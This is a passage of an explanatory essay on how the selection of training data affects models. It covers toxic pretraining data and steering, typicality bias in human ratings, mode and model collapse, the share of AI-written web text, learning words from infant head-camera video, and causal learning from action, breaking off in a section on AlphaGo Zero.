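Developers remove toxic text because they don't want models to write it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this works when models also go through post-training. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's data. An automated service then rated the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100.

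Before any correction, the models reflected the toxicity of their training data. In response to one set of provocative prompts, average toxicity was 41 for the model trained without 4chan posts and 50 for the one trained with 10%. After the researchers tried to make both models less toxic, the one trained with 4chan posts scored lower. Steering, one of their methods, finds directions in a model's internal numbers that correspond to toxicity and pushes the numbers away from them while the model writes. Mild steering reduced toxicity to 36 in the model trained without 4chan posts and to 16 in the model trained with them, at almost the same loss on ordinary text. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, a common form of post-training, brought the scores to 39 and 27, respectively. Further training on example answers alone left the models nearly equal, at 39 and 38.

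Li and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen little toxic text represents toxicity with the same internal numbers as unrelated things, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those things too. They measured this overlap in a toy model as the largest value of $|v_i \cdot v_j|$, where $v_i$ is the direction of one feature and $v_j$ that of any other. As they added data about a rare feature, its overlap with the others fell. In the real models, simple classifiers detected toxicity from the internal numbers more accurately when the training data included 4chan.

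Under steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training data, and it rose again beyond that. Strong steering reduced the toxicity score to 3 but raised the model's loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, a large increase. All the evidence comes from small models, one forum and an automated judge, so the best share for a large model could be different. The experiment does show that a filter can affect a model in ways its designers did not intend, since removing the toxic text made the model less toxic at first but also harder to correct.

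### Which effects scale can remove

A larger model can learn to separate junk from useful text if the junk is recognizable from the text itself, as random letters and shuffled words are. It should also be able to separate the kinds of text under a covariate shift, such as a collection with too much advertising and too little advice, as long as it sees enough of the advice to learn it. But scale doesn't correct the proportions. A model that fits its data better reproduces them more accurately, and they will show in its output wherever a prompt leaves open what kind of text should follow.

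Mohri and colleagues showed that large models can tolerate documents that a filter would reject, but this is not evidence that a model trained only on the accepted documents can work out what the rejected ones contained. Such a model may infer facts that the accepted pages also imply, as language models did with the usual colour of bananas. It is unlikely to learn Chinese exam material that no English page discusses, just as more computing power did not teach OpenCLIP the spatial relations that captions leave out.

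Scale is least likely to help with a conditional shift, where the selection has changed the answers. In the invented chemistry example, a model that fit the published record perfectly would still overestimate how often reactions work. Removing the quality filter would not help either, because an unfiltered crawl contains only the failures that chemists chose to write up.

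## Human ratings of model output and model text on the web

People go on choosing after pretraining. In post-training, developers have the model write two or more answers to the same question, such as how to stop a tap from dripping, and raters say which one they prefer. From many thousands of these choices, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They usually assume that a rater's chance of preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

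$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher than another wins about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

A label such as "tabby" describes a photograph, and someone who knows cats can check it. A rating instead ranks two things that the model wrote. A rater may sincerely prefer the first answer about the tap for its advice, tone or length, even when both answers are wrong. Raters also cannot choose an answer that the model never offered. Ratings therefore carry a great deal of information about what people like to read, but little about how common things are in the world.

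### A preference for familiar wording

One thing people seem to like is wording they have met before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and measure how familiar an answer is by the probability that the model gave it before post-training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Such a model has learned from an enormous amount of text what people usually write. If raters reward familiarity, the learned score has two parts that vary between answers:

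$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real merit and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy under that penalty, meaning the best way to spread probability over answers, is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Putting the biased score into this expression turns the term with $\alpha$ into an extra power of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

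$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose three answers have equal merit and the original model gives them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At an exponent of 5, the first answer would have a probability of 0.92. Without the bias, the exponent would be 1 and the three probabilities would not change.

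To estimate $\alpha$, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a collection of answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical had between 1.4 and 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

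Some of this preference may be reasonable, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose is probably easier for a model to predict. The estimates also don't fit directly into the formula, which uses the log-probability of a whole answer, whereas the researchers used the average per token. For an answer of 100 tokens, 0.57 per unit of the average is only 0.0057 per unit of the total. With an invented $\beta$ of 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.06 instead of 6.7. Even a small exponent can matter for long answers, whose total log-probabilities may be far apart, but the data are much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

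Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training. A post-trained model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time, so they instead ask for five jokes at once, with the probability of each. This helps because the most likely list of five jokes contains different ones, while repeated single requests favor the same most likely joke. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests, without making the models less accurate on factual questions. The restored variety comes from the pretraining text, so it still reflects how that text was selected.

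### Other reasons why answers become too uniform or too varied

Researchers call a model's concentration on a few answers mode collapse, and it has causes other than ratings. When $\beta$ is small, even a slight difference in merit can have a large effect. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, being better by 0.1 points multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by more than seven. Variety can also fall before ratings are used. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to draw at random from a stated distribution, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. They repeated each request 200 times and measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the target.

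This error averaged 0.20 for the original version of Mistral 7B and 0.45 for the version trained to follow instructions. By public accounts, its makers trained the second version on example answers but not on ratings. In the OLMo 2 family, whose makers published every stage, the error rose from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after training on problems with checkable answers. Training on example answers therefore contributed about as much to the increase as preference training did.

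Jang and colleagues also found that a model can describe a distribution that it fails to reproduce. GPT-4o answered A in all 200 draws from the 70–30 distribution, yet gave the correct percentages when asked to describe it. This is weak evidence, because the prompt had already stated those percentages. In a stronger test, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion-poll questions in the role of many different respondents. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46 compared with the real poll results. When the researchers asked the model directly how people's answers were distributed, the error fell to 0.22.

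This bears on the third premise, that a learner absorbs people's choices together with the world. A model that gives the most common answer far too often when it plays a respondent can still estimate the frequencies of answers better when asked for them. But an error of 0.22 is large, since more than a fifth of the answers would have to change.

Fine-tuned models can also produce answers that are too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare how often two independent answers to the same question coincide:

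$$R = \frac{\sum_i q_i^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of people who give answer $i$, and $q_i is the model's probability of giving it. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers are too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means that they are too varied. In the example with three answers, squaring the probabilities raised the chance of a match from 0.38 to 0.50. If people gave the three answers with the original probabilities, $R$ would be about 1.3.

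The researchers tested four small models already trained to follow instructions. On questions from three opinion surveys, three of the four were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the researchers measured how similar programs were in structure. The two Gemma models' programs were more uniform than human-written ones and the two Qwen models' programs were more varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. In a separate experiment with an artificial language, small networks trained from scratch were too varied when they had the least data, because they had not yet learned which words were common.

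Further training on people's own answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer answers could move a ratio further from 1. One of the Qwen models started close to 1 and rose to 2.22 on an American survey before falling back towards 1.

Like sampling error, these errors shrink as the data grow, but typicality bias does not, and in this it resembles the selection bias in the online cat photos. To recover the variety of human answers, a developer needs a sample of the answers people give rather than the answers raters prefer.

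### How much of the web models now write

People post some model output on the web, and crawlers collect it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from 71 of Common Crawl's crawls and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. They estimate that 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

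That figure mixes old pages with new ones. Using English pages from the Internet Archive, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of new pages by mid-2025. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found the same percentage in a July 2026 crawl, among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Pew Research Center, which published the essay, notes in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date. The share is higher for articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the marketing firm Graphite in which AI was the main writer of about half of new English-language articles, a share that has been roughly level since early 2025. The best current estimate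 for new English pages is therefore between a third and a half.

The estimates for all pages, old and new, disagree more. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 10% of English pages, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for pages only in English. Both teams used the same open detector on pages from Common Crawl. But Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector, left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and corrected for AI text that the detectors missed. These choices probably explain part of the gap, but may not explain all of it.

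Common Crawl selects pages partly by how well linked their domains are, so it collects less model-written text than a crawler that ignored links would. In the August 2026 crawl, AI had written or edited text on 11.6% of pages from the most central domains and 27.5% of pages from the least central. Quality filters could have the opposite effect, because some were trained on model-written examples of good text.

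Model text also differs from human text in ways one would expect from the ratings. Dolezal and colleagues represented the meaning of web pages as lists of numbers and found that AI pages were on average 33% more similar to one another than other pages were. The tone of AI pages was also about twice as positive. But they found no significant sign that the web's writing style was becoming more uniform or its facts less accurate as the share of AI text grew. Small habits do spread, such as the use of em dashes, which are common in journalism and academic writing and even more common in model text. Bestvater and colleagues count about twice as many em dashes per word in recent pages as in early 2023.

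### When models learn from model output

Model collapse is the loss of variety that builds up over generations of models when each learns from the output of earlier ones. It is different from mode collapse. Rare things disappear first. Suppose that 1% of texts about taps mention washers, and that each model learns from 100 texts by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 texts mentions washers, in which case no later model in the line can learn about them.

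How far this goes depends on what happens to the older data. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out two cases, using a bell-shaped distribution in place of real text or pictures. If each generation's output replaces the data before it, the variance, which measures the spread, eventually shrinks to zero. If the output accumulates beside the original data, the average variance settles at a fixed fraction of the original:

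$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples that each generation adds. With 100 samples, the fraction is about 98%, so hardly any variety is lost. Accumulation is also closer to what happens on the web, where many old pages stay up and Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008.

Both results assume that model output enters the data at random, but people select what they post. They may, for example, generate four pictures and post the one they like. Qiao and colleagues represent this selection by keeping only the samples closest to a fixed target in each generation. They prove that the variance then falls to zero even when the data accumulate, at a rate no slower than $t^{-\psi}$, where $t$ is the number of generations and $\psi$ is larger when the kept samples are more tightly clustered. If the target is the average and people keep the closest quarter of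 the samples, $\psi$ is about 0.97 in one dimension, so doubling the number of generations roughly halves the variance. The original data can't prevent this, because after $t$ generations they make up only $1/(t+1)$ of the total.

In experiments with an image generator, the effect of selection depended on the reference pictures. In each of ten rounds, the researchers kept a quarter of the generated pictures, and they compared several ways of choosing them. When some kinds of object were much more common than others in the reference set, keeping the pictures closest to its centre covered less of the real variety than keeping pictures at random (0.35 against 0.48 on a standard measure). Combining the references of ten parties, each with a different uneven set, raised the score to 0.58. When each party had an even mix of objects, ordinary selection slowed the collapse. It also helped with photographs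 of faces, perhaps because even an uneven set of faces contains most of what faces have in common. Selection thus reduces variety mainly when it relies on a narrow standard of what is good.

Damien Ferbach and colleagues published an earlier theory in 2024 that dealt directly with people's preferences. As Qiao and colleagues summarise it, retraining a model on the outputs that people prefer makes the variance vanish. An invented example shows why. Half of a model's answers about taps are conventional and half are unusual, and people are twice as likely to post the conventional ones. If each new model learns only from the posted answers, the odds of a conventional answer double every round, and after ten rounds 99.9% of the answers are conventional.

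New human writing greatly changes the outcome. If three quarters of the data in every round are new human answers, still evenly divided, and a quarter are posted model answers, the share of conventional answers settles at about 55%. With AI text on about 24% of crawled pages, the web is now closer to this second case. The proof by Qiao and colleagues does not cover it, because their model adds no new human data after the first generation. But the 55% depends on people continuing to write unusual answers as often as before. If they pick up the models' habits, or let models edit what they write, the human part of the data will also drift toward conventional answers.

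## Learning from unselected video and images

People choose which photographs to caption and which answers to rate, but nobody selects raw experience before it reaches a learner, writes a caption to match the view, or places a subject in the frame. A toddler who crawls under the kitchen table may see a chair leg and the tip of Miso's tail while her father talks on the phone about the car. The half-visible cat that Gopnik found missing online is an ordinary sight from there.

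### What a camera on a child's head records

Researchers have recorded this kind of experience with head-mounted cameras on small children. SAYCam, a widely used collection, holds roughly 500 hours of video from three children, known as S, A and Y, between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. Their families recorded about two hours a week. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), the project encouraged them to record one hour at a fixed time and the other at a random time, so much of the footage was recorded whether or not anything interesting was happening. BabyView, a newer collection, uses a camera with better sound and a taller field of view. One of its 2025 releases contains 863 hours of video.

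Nobody picked out the moments that show a cat clearly, though some selection remains because parents volunteer and someone has to put the camera on the child.

*Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines how often adults talk about what a child can see. The researchers used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched the video frames recorded during it, and kept the highest score. To check the scores, they asked people to match an utterance to one of four frames, or a frame to one of four utterances. People did better when CLIP's score was higher, and were right about half the time at a score of 0.25.

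In 19 English-speaking families, only 12.64% of adults' utterances closely matched what the child saw, at a CLIP score threshold of 0.24. The share was nearer 8% in some families and nearer 16% in others. "There's your green chair" counted as a match, but a promise of cows on the next trip to Ohio did not. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because CLIP, which was trained on captions, gave low scores to some pairs that people could match. The measure also misses words that come slightly early, such as "ball" spoken two seconds before the ball rolls into view.

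Infants' head-camera images also differ from web photographs. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) identified each individual object in eight categories, such as cups, chairs and spoons, in images from 87 mealtimes of 14 infants. On average, the most frequent object accounted for 48% of an infant's views of its category, and the three most frequent for 78%. ImageNet has around 1,300 pictures per category, mostly of different objects. An infant sees far fewer different cups, but she sees her own in many positions and places, such as upside down, on the floor or in the dishwasher.

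### Learning words from one child's recordings

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model called CVCL on 61 hours of child S's recordings. CVCL learns as CLIP does, but from video frames and the words spoken at the time instead of photographs and captions. The part that processes images had already been trained, only on video from the same child. Vong and Lake summarise this experiment and extend it to all three children in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025).

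To test the model, the researchers gave it a word, such as "ball", and four frames from the child's recordings. It chose the right frame 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on far more data, scored 66.7% on the same test. A fairly general learning method can therefore learn a number of common words from what one child sees and hears.

The training and test frames in that experiment came from the same videos, so the model might have memorised particular scenes. Vong and Lake ruled this out as the main explanation. A version trained on other videos of child S, with automatic transcripts, still scored 57.1%. Training on all of S's recordings, about 3.5 times the original model's data, raised accuracy only to 63.2%. On a new test with 41 categories, the best models scored 51% for child S, 49% for Y and 43% for A. The researchers suspect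 that A's recordings were harder to learn from because the parents often talk to each other in them about things out of view.

These models still did not learn the way a child does. CVCL went through the recordings up to 400 times in shuffled order, and the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has argued that this undermines any conclusion about children. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) responded in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* by presenting child S's recordings in the order the child experienced them. A simple version of this training reached only 28% accuracy, compared with 57% for shuffled and repeated training. Accuracy rose to 43% when the model also learned from the pictures alone, grouped the video into events of about three minutes, and repeatedly revisited stored material, using a store large enough to hold 60% of the stream.

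Shuffling adds no information about the world, so the gap between 28% and 57% measures how badly the usual training method handles a continuous stream. The gap would probably exist even if the stream consisted of well-framed photographs.

In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reintroduced curation by filtering the infant video. They removed very short clips, unclear speech and any clip whose words did not match the video closely enough, which left 138 of SAYCam's 478 hours. When they replaced the remaining speech with GPT-4o captions, the average test score rose only from 63.9% to 65.4%, and the score for choosing which of four pictures matched a word rose from 32.4% to 34.3%. Better captions evidently don't guarantee much better learning. But the filter had already removed the worst mismatches, and both versions received further training on examples of most of the test tasks,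 which may have hidden some of the difference.

### The same models on four kinds of data

In *EgoBabyVLM* (May 2026), Lin, Rust and colleagues came close to the test proposed in the first section, which was to train the same program on raw and on curated data. They trained two kinds of model on four collections: BabyView; Ego4D, video from adults' head cameras; a sample of online instructional videos; and COCO-MC, which combines COCO's captions with photographs. Each collection supplied about 1.1 million words of text, 4 million images, and 400,000 to 500,000 image-text pairs.

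COCO-MC is unusually well curated. COCO had too few photographs, so the researchers used one model to find the 30 best matches for each caption among a billion web images. A second model scored these matches, and the researchers kept at most five per caption that scored above 0.9.

To measure image-text match for a whole collection, Lin and colleagues computed CLIP's score for every true pair, then shuffled the texts and scored the random pairs. Let $P(s)$ be the share of true pairs with score $s$, $Q(s)$ the share of random pairs with that score, and $M(s)$ the average of the two. The match is

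$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s P(s)\log_2\frac{P(s)}{M(s)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_s Q(s)\log_2\frac{Q(s)}{M(s)}$$

This is 0 if true pairs have the same scores as random ones, and 1 if the two sets of scores never overlap. The table shows the match for each collection and the models' accuracy on a test where they choose which of two pictures fits a word or sentence, and where guessing gives 50%. CLIP+ is a CLIP-type model that also keeps learning from pictures alone and text alone. LLaVA learns to write the text that goes with a picture.

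| | Image-text match | CLIP+, nouns only | CLIP+, all tasks | LLaVA, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Ego4D | 0.017 | 49.7% | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 59.8% | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| COCO-MC | 0.916 | 77.5% | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The 0.012 for BabyView means that true pairs, taken together, score almost the same as random ones, not that 1.2% of utterances match. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' 12.64%, since a minority of clear matches barely shifts the overall distribution, and some random pairs would probably pass their threshold too.

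With similar amounts of data, these models learned a good deal about words and pictures from curated pairs but almost nothing the test could detect from the infant recordings. The two kinds of data lead to different generalisation, as the argument claims, but here the model trained on raw experience generalises worse. Children learn words from this kind of input, so either they learn differently or they use information that a frame and a transcript leave out. Lin and colleagues suggest several possibilities, including where the speaker is looking or pointing, what happened a few seconds earlier, and the results of the child's own actions.

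### What the shuffled captions show

BabyView and COCO-MC differ in much more than how well the words match the pictures. To isolate the effect of matching, Lin and colleagues kept COCO-MC's photographs and captions but moved some of the captions to the wrong photographs. The accuracy of CLIP+ fell as follows:

| Captions moved | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+ | 66.5% | 65.9% | 64.6% | 61.2% | 48.8% |
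| LLaVA | 61.9% | 57.7% | 55.3% | 50.9% | 49.4% |

They conclude that this confirms matching as "the causal factor". The last column does show that some correct pairs are necessary. A model can't learn what "cup" means from unrelated pictures and captions, however good the pictures and captions are individually.

The results in the other columns weaken the conclusion. With three quarters of the captions on the wrong pictures, CLIP+ kept about 70% of its lead over the fully shuffled version and still did better than the model trained on instructional video. By the researchers' various measures of how well text matches images, instructional video falls between COCO-MC with a quarter of its captions moved and COCO-MC with three quarters moved. If matching were all that mattered, CLIP+ should have scored between 61.2% and 65.9% when trained on instructional video. It scored 56.1%, so at least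 five points of the shortfall must come from something else, such as the framing of the pictures or the way people talk in videos.

If about an eighth of adults' utterances match what the child sees, the closest comparison to infant video would be COCO-MC with seven eighths of its captions moved. The experiment has no result between three quarters and all. A straight line between those two points gives about 55%, close to the 53.6% for BabyView. But the score falls more steeply as more captions are moved, so the true figure could well be higher, which would leave part of BabyView's disadvantage unexplained.

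Random shuffling also produces mismatches unlike those in family life. It might pair a caption about a giraffe with a picture of a bathroom once and a train the next time, and such errors tend to cancel out. A parent may ask "Do you want some milk?" every morning in front of the same closed fridge, which could teach a model that "milk" means a white door. But a learner that remembered the question until the milk appeared could learn the right meaning, which would be impossible with the shuffled giraffe caption.

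How much mismatch is harmful also depends on the learner. LLaVA fell back to chance, or close to it, when three quarters of the captions were moved, while CLIP+ lost only 5.3 points. Both models were small, so a larger one or a better method might learn more from BabyView. Lin and colleagues have made this a public challenge in which entrants may train only on BabyView.

### Whether clear pictures make a fair test

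The test favours curated training to some extent. Its pictures came from an image generator, which was instructed to make the two options easy to tell apart. For single words, a filter based on a CLIP-type model then removed every trial in which the right picture did not score higher than the wrong one. The remaining single-word trials are therefore ones that a model trained on curated web data gets right. The test pictures also look much more like COCO's photographs than like BabyView's video frames, so there is a covariate shift for the model trained on BabyView but hardly any for the model trained on COCO-MC.

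CVCL's results show the effect of such a shift. It scored 61.6% on frames from recordings of the child whose video it was trained on. Lin and colleagues tested it on clear pictures from tests made for children, and it chose the right picture out of four only 27.7% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. On the same test, CLIP+ scored 30.0% when trained on BabyView and 62.2% when trained on COCO-MC. A model that scores near chance on this test may therefore have learned words that it can apply only to scenes like those in its training data.

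It is still reasonable to test these models on clear pictures. Ramirez and colleagues recount that infants between 6 and 12 months old who hear a familiar word look at the right one of two pictures, even if they have never seen that particular object. Children can thus apply words learned in everyday scenes to clear pictures, and these models mostly can't. To complete the comparison, someone would have to test the COCO-MC model on frames from children's recordings. CLIP scored 66.7% on child S's frames, which suggests that curated training carries over to messy views fairly well, but CLIP learned from about 800 times as many pairs as the COCO-MC model.

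### Images without captions

If poor matching were the whole problem, models that learn from images alone should not have it. Some self-supervised methods train a network on images alone by having it give similar numbers to two altered crops of the same picture. In 2022 Priya Goyal and colleagues at Meta used such a method to train models on billions of random public Instagram pictures. They reported that these models were more robust to unfamiliar kinds of picture, and fairer across groups of people, than models trained on ImageNet. The largest had ten billion parameters, so some of the improvement may have come from size.

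Meta returned to curation for DINOv2 (2023), its next well-known model of this kind. The company selected 142 million web images that resembled pictures in trusted collections such as ImageNet, much as a quality filter selects text that resembles a reference set. Training on these images gave clearly better results on most tests than training on the same number of random images from the same pool, but the results were about equal on tests about whole scenes. Meta also trained DINOv3 (2025) on selected images, about 1.7 billion out of some 17 billion from Instagram.

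In this research "uncurated" means only that the developers did not filter the pictures. People had still taken them and decided to post them, so neither Goyal's models nor DINOv2 can tell us much about raw experience. Lin and colleagues' study does, because before any training with words they trained a DINOv2-type network on about 4 million images from each collection. They then kept each network fixed and trained a small additional component for each test:

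| | BabyView | Ego4D | Instructional video | COCO-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 52.9% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 71.9% |
| Labelling the parts of a scene | 27.8% | 27.4% | 29.4% | 38.0% |
| Counting objects | 34.9% | 29.1% | 32.0% | 38.7% |
| Error in judging distance (metres, lower is better) | 0.534 | 0.514 | 0.477 | 0.383 |

Curated photographs gave better results in every row, so mismatched speech can't be the only reason infant recordings are hard to learn from. The first two rows favour COCO-MC, since ImageNet also consists of web photographs and the scenes in the second test come from COCO itself. Such similarity doesn't explain the last row as easily, because it tests how well a model judges distances in ordinary indoor rooms. The infants' cameras recorded such rooms for hundreds of hours, yet the infant video gave the worst result of the four.

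One likely reason is that four million frames from a few dozen homes contain many near-copies, while four million web photographs show a vast number of places. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of people's selection from that of variety. Separating them would require millions of unposed snapshots from as many different places as the web photographs show.

The study did not test fairness or robustness to unusual kinds of picture, so it has no head-camera results to compare with Goyal's. There is little reason to expect such video to be fairer, because a model trained on BabyView learns from only 31 children's recordings, and even a heavily filtered web collection shows more kinds of household. Wang and colleagues did test their infant-trained model on tasks made from adults' head-camera video. It scored 41.1%, compared with 31.8% for guessing, so what it learned from the infants'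 point of view carried over only partly to the adults'.

### Children's data are selected too

The developmental psychologist Linda Smith, a co-author of the mealtime study, has argued for years that an infant's experience is far from a random sample of the world. In a 2018 article, she and her colleagues described infants as creating a curriculum for themselves as their bodies develop. Young babies see many faces because they can't go anywhere and adults lean over them. Older babies see more hands and the objects those hands hold. A toddler's arms are short, so a toy she picks up can fill most of her view, giving her a large, centred image of a single object without a photographer having to frame it.

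Caregivers also select what children see and hear. They buy the cup, put it on the tray and decide when to name it. They also bring curated pictures into the home. Several of the closest matches that Tan and colleagues found came from adults reading aloud from picture books, whose illustrators had drawn the animals to be recognised. Evolution is another source of selection, acting over a much longer period. It shaped eyes and brains that respond to some things more than others before any learning begins.

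The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks raw experience is unbiased. Nearly every cup in the world has no chance of entering a particular infant's sample, which is selection bias as described earlier, and reweighting the cups she does see would not supply the missing ones. The psychologist Carolyn Mervis studied her own son. His idea of a duck had to come mostly from a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser, whereas a web collection would have shown him thousands of real ducks.

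Photo collections and an infant's experience are both selective, but they leave out different things. People who post photographs leave out bad views of objects, so a collection can contain a million cups but hardly any seen from below. An infant's circumstances limit which objects she encounters, but once a cup is in the house, she sees it from every angle, including useless ones.

That narrow but thorough sample may even help learning. Ramirez and colleagues found that infants' views of a category form connected clusters of very similar images. They also found that models trained on small artificial datasets with a similar mix of near-repeats and very different views could recognise new objects after little training. If this holds for larger models, developers could add many awkward views of a few objects to the usual datasets, which have a single good view of each of many objects. They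 would not need footage from a child's head camera to do this.

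## Learning from one's own actions instead of human records

A toddler who wants to see the underside of her cup can turn it over. A model trained on video from her head camera is given the same view, but it cannot turn the cup back to check something. Such video avoids much of the selection found in photo collections, though it is still a record of someone else's actions.

### What acting adds to watching

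A learner that can act can choose its next example. Suppose a valve has 1,000 positions and drips at every position past some unknown point. Someone who can set the valve herself tries the middle position, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, and finds the point within ten tries. If another person sets the valve at random, she must wait until both the last dry position and the first dripping one have come up, which takes about 1,500 observations on average.

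A learner that acts also gets data on its own mistakes. A model that imitates experts is trained only on the situations that experts get into, so one small error can put it in a situation where it has nothing to imitate. The forum post about the tap leaves out the writer's two failed attempts, so it won't help a reader who repeats one of them.

Finally, a system that acts can separate cause from correlation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 taps drip, half of them slightly and half badly. Owners call a plumber for 10% of the slight leaks and 90% of the bad ones, and fix the other taps themselves. The table shows how many taps are dry a month later, first in these records and then in a trial where a coin toss decides who fixes each tap.

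| | Slight leaks | Bad leaks | All leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, plumber | 90 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 54% |
| Records, owner | 720 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 74% |
| Trial, plumber | 450 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 70% |
| Trial, owner | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 50% |

In the records, plumbers do 20 points worse than owners, although they do better on each kind of leak, because people call them mainly for the hard cases. The coin toss gives both groups the same mix of leaks, and plumbers come out 20 points ahead. If $l$ is the kind of leak, the records and the trial measure two different things:

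$$P(\text{dry} \mid \text{plumber}) = \sum_l P(\text{dry} \mid \text{plumber}, l)\,P(l \mid \text{plumber})$$

$$P(\text{dry} \mid do(\text{plumber})) = \sum_l P(\text{dry} \mid \text{plumber}, l)\,P(l)$$

The $do$ means that someone sends a plumber regardless of how bad the leak is. The error comes from how people chose when to act. It is not selection bias as defined earlier, because every tap is in the records and every label is correct. If the records include how bad each leak was, a statistician can correct the error by weighting each level of severity by its share of all leaks. If they don't, neither more of the same records nor a larger model will correct it.

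### Reading about experiments

A learner that only reads can still get the right answer about plumbers, because people also write up trials. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. They also tested whether a model can learn from such records how to run experiments of its own.

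In their simplest test, five variables, A to E, influence one another in a pattern that changes every round. An expert program sets each variable in turn, measures the effect on the others, and then uses the results to make one named variable as large as possible. The model learned only by imitating recordings of this expert, and in those recordings D never affected E. The researchers then let the model act in rounds where the strongest influence on E ran through D. It carried out the experiments, used the new connection and scored close to the maximum. Its choices were much closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules based on correlations.

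Lampinen and colleagues also gave written puzzles to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In each puzzle, one property of the objects (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward, but the model was not told which. The prompt included four worked examples covering two of the properties. The model could often discover by experiment that the third property determined the reward, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

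A model can therefore learn a strategy for acting by watching, provided that the records contain experiments and the model can run its own when it needs to. But the artificial worlds were small and the expert in them behaved almost perfectly, whereas the published record of real experiments underreports failures. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that train by acting to develop more robust strategies.

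### Go with and without human games

The board game Go allows a direct comparison between learning from human records and learning without them. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. One of its networks had first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well.

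A year later, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented AlphaGo Zero, which knew the rules but started from random moves and saw no human games. In each position, its network gives every move $a$ a probability $p_a$ and produces an estimate $v$ of who will win. A search guided by the network then runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, which yields better move probabilities $\pi_a$. When the game ends, the result $z$ is $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

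$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

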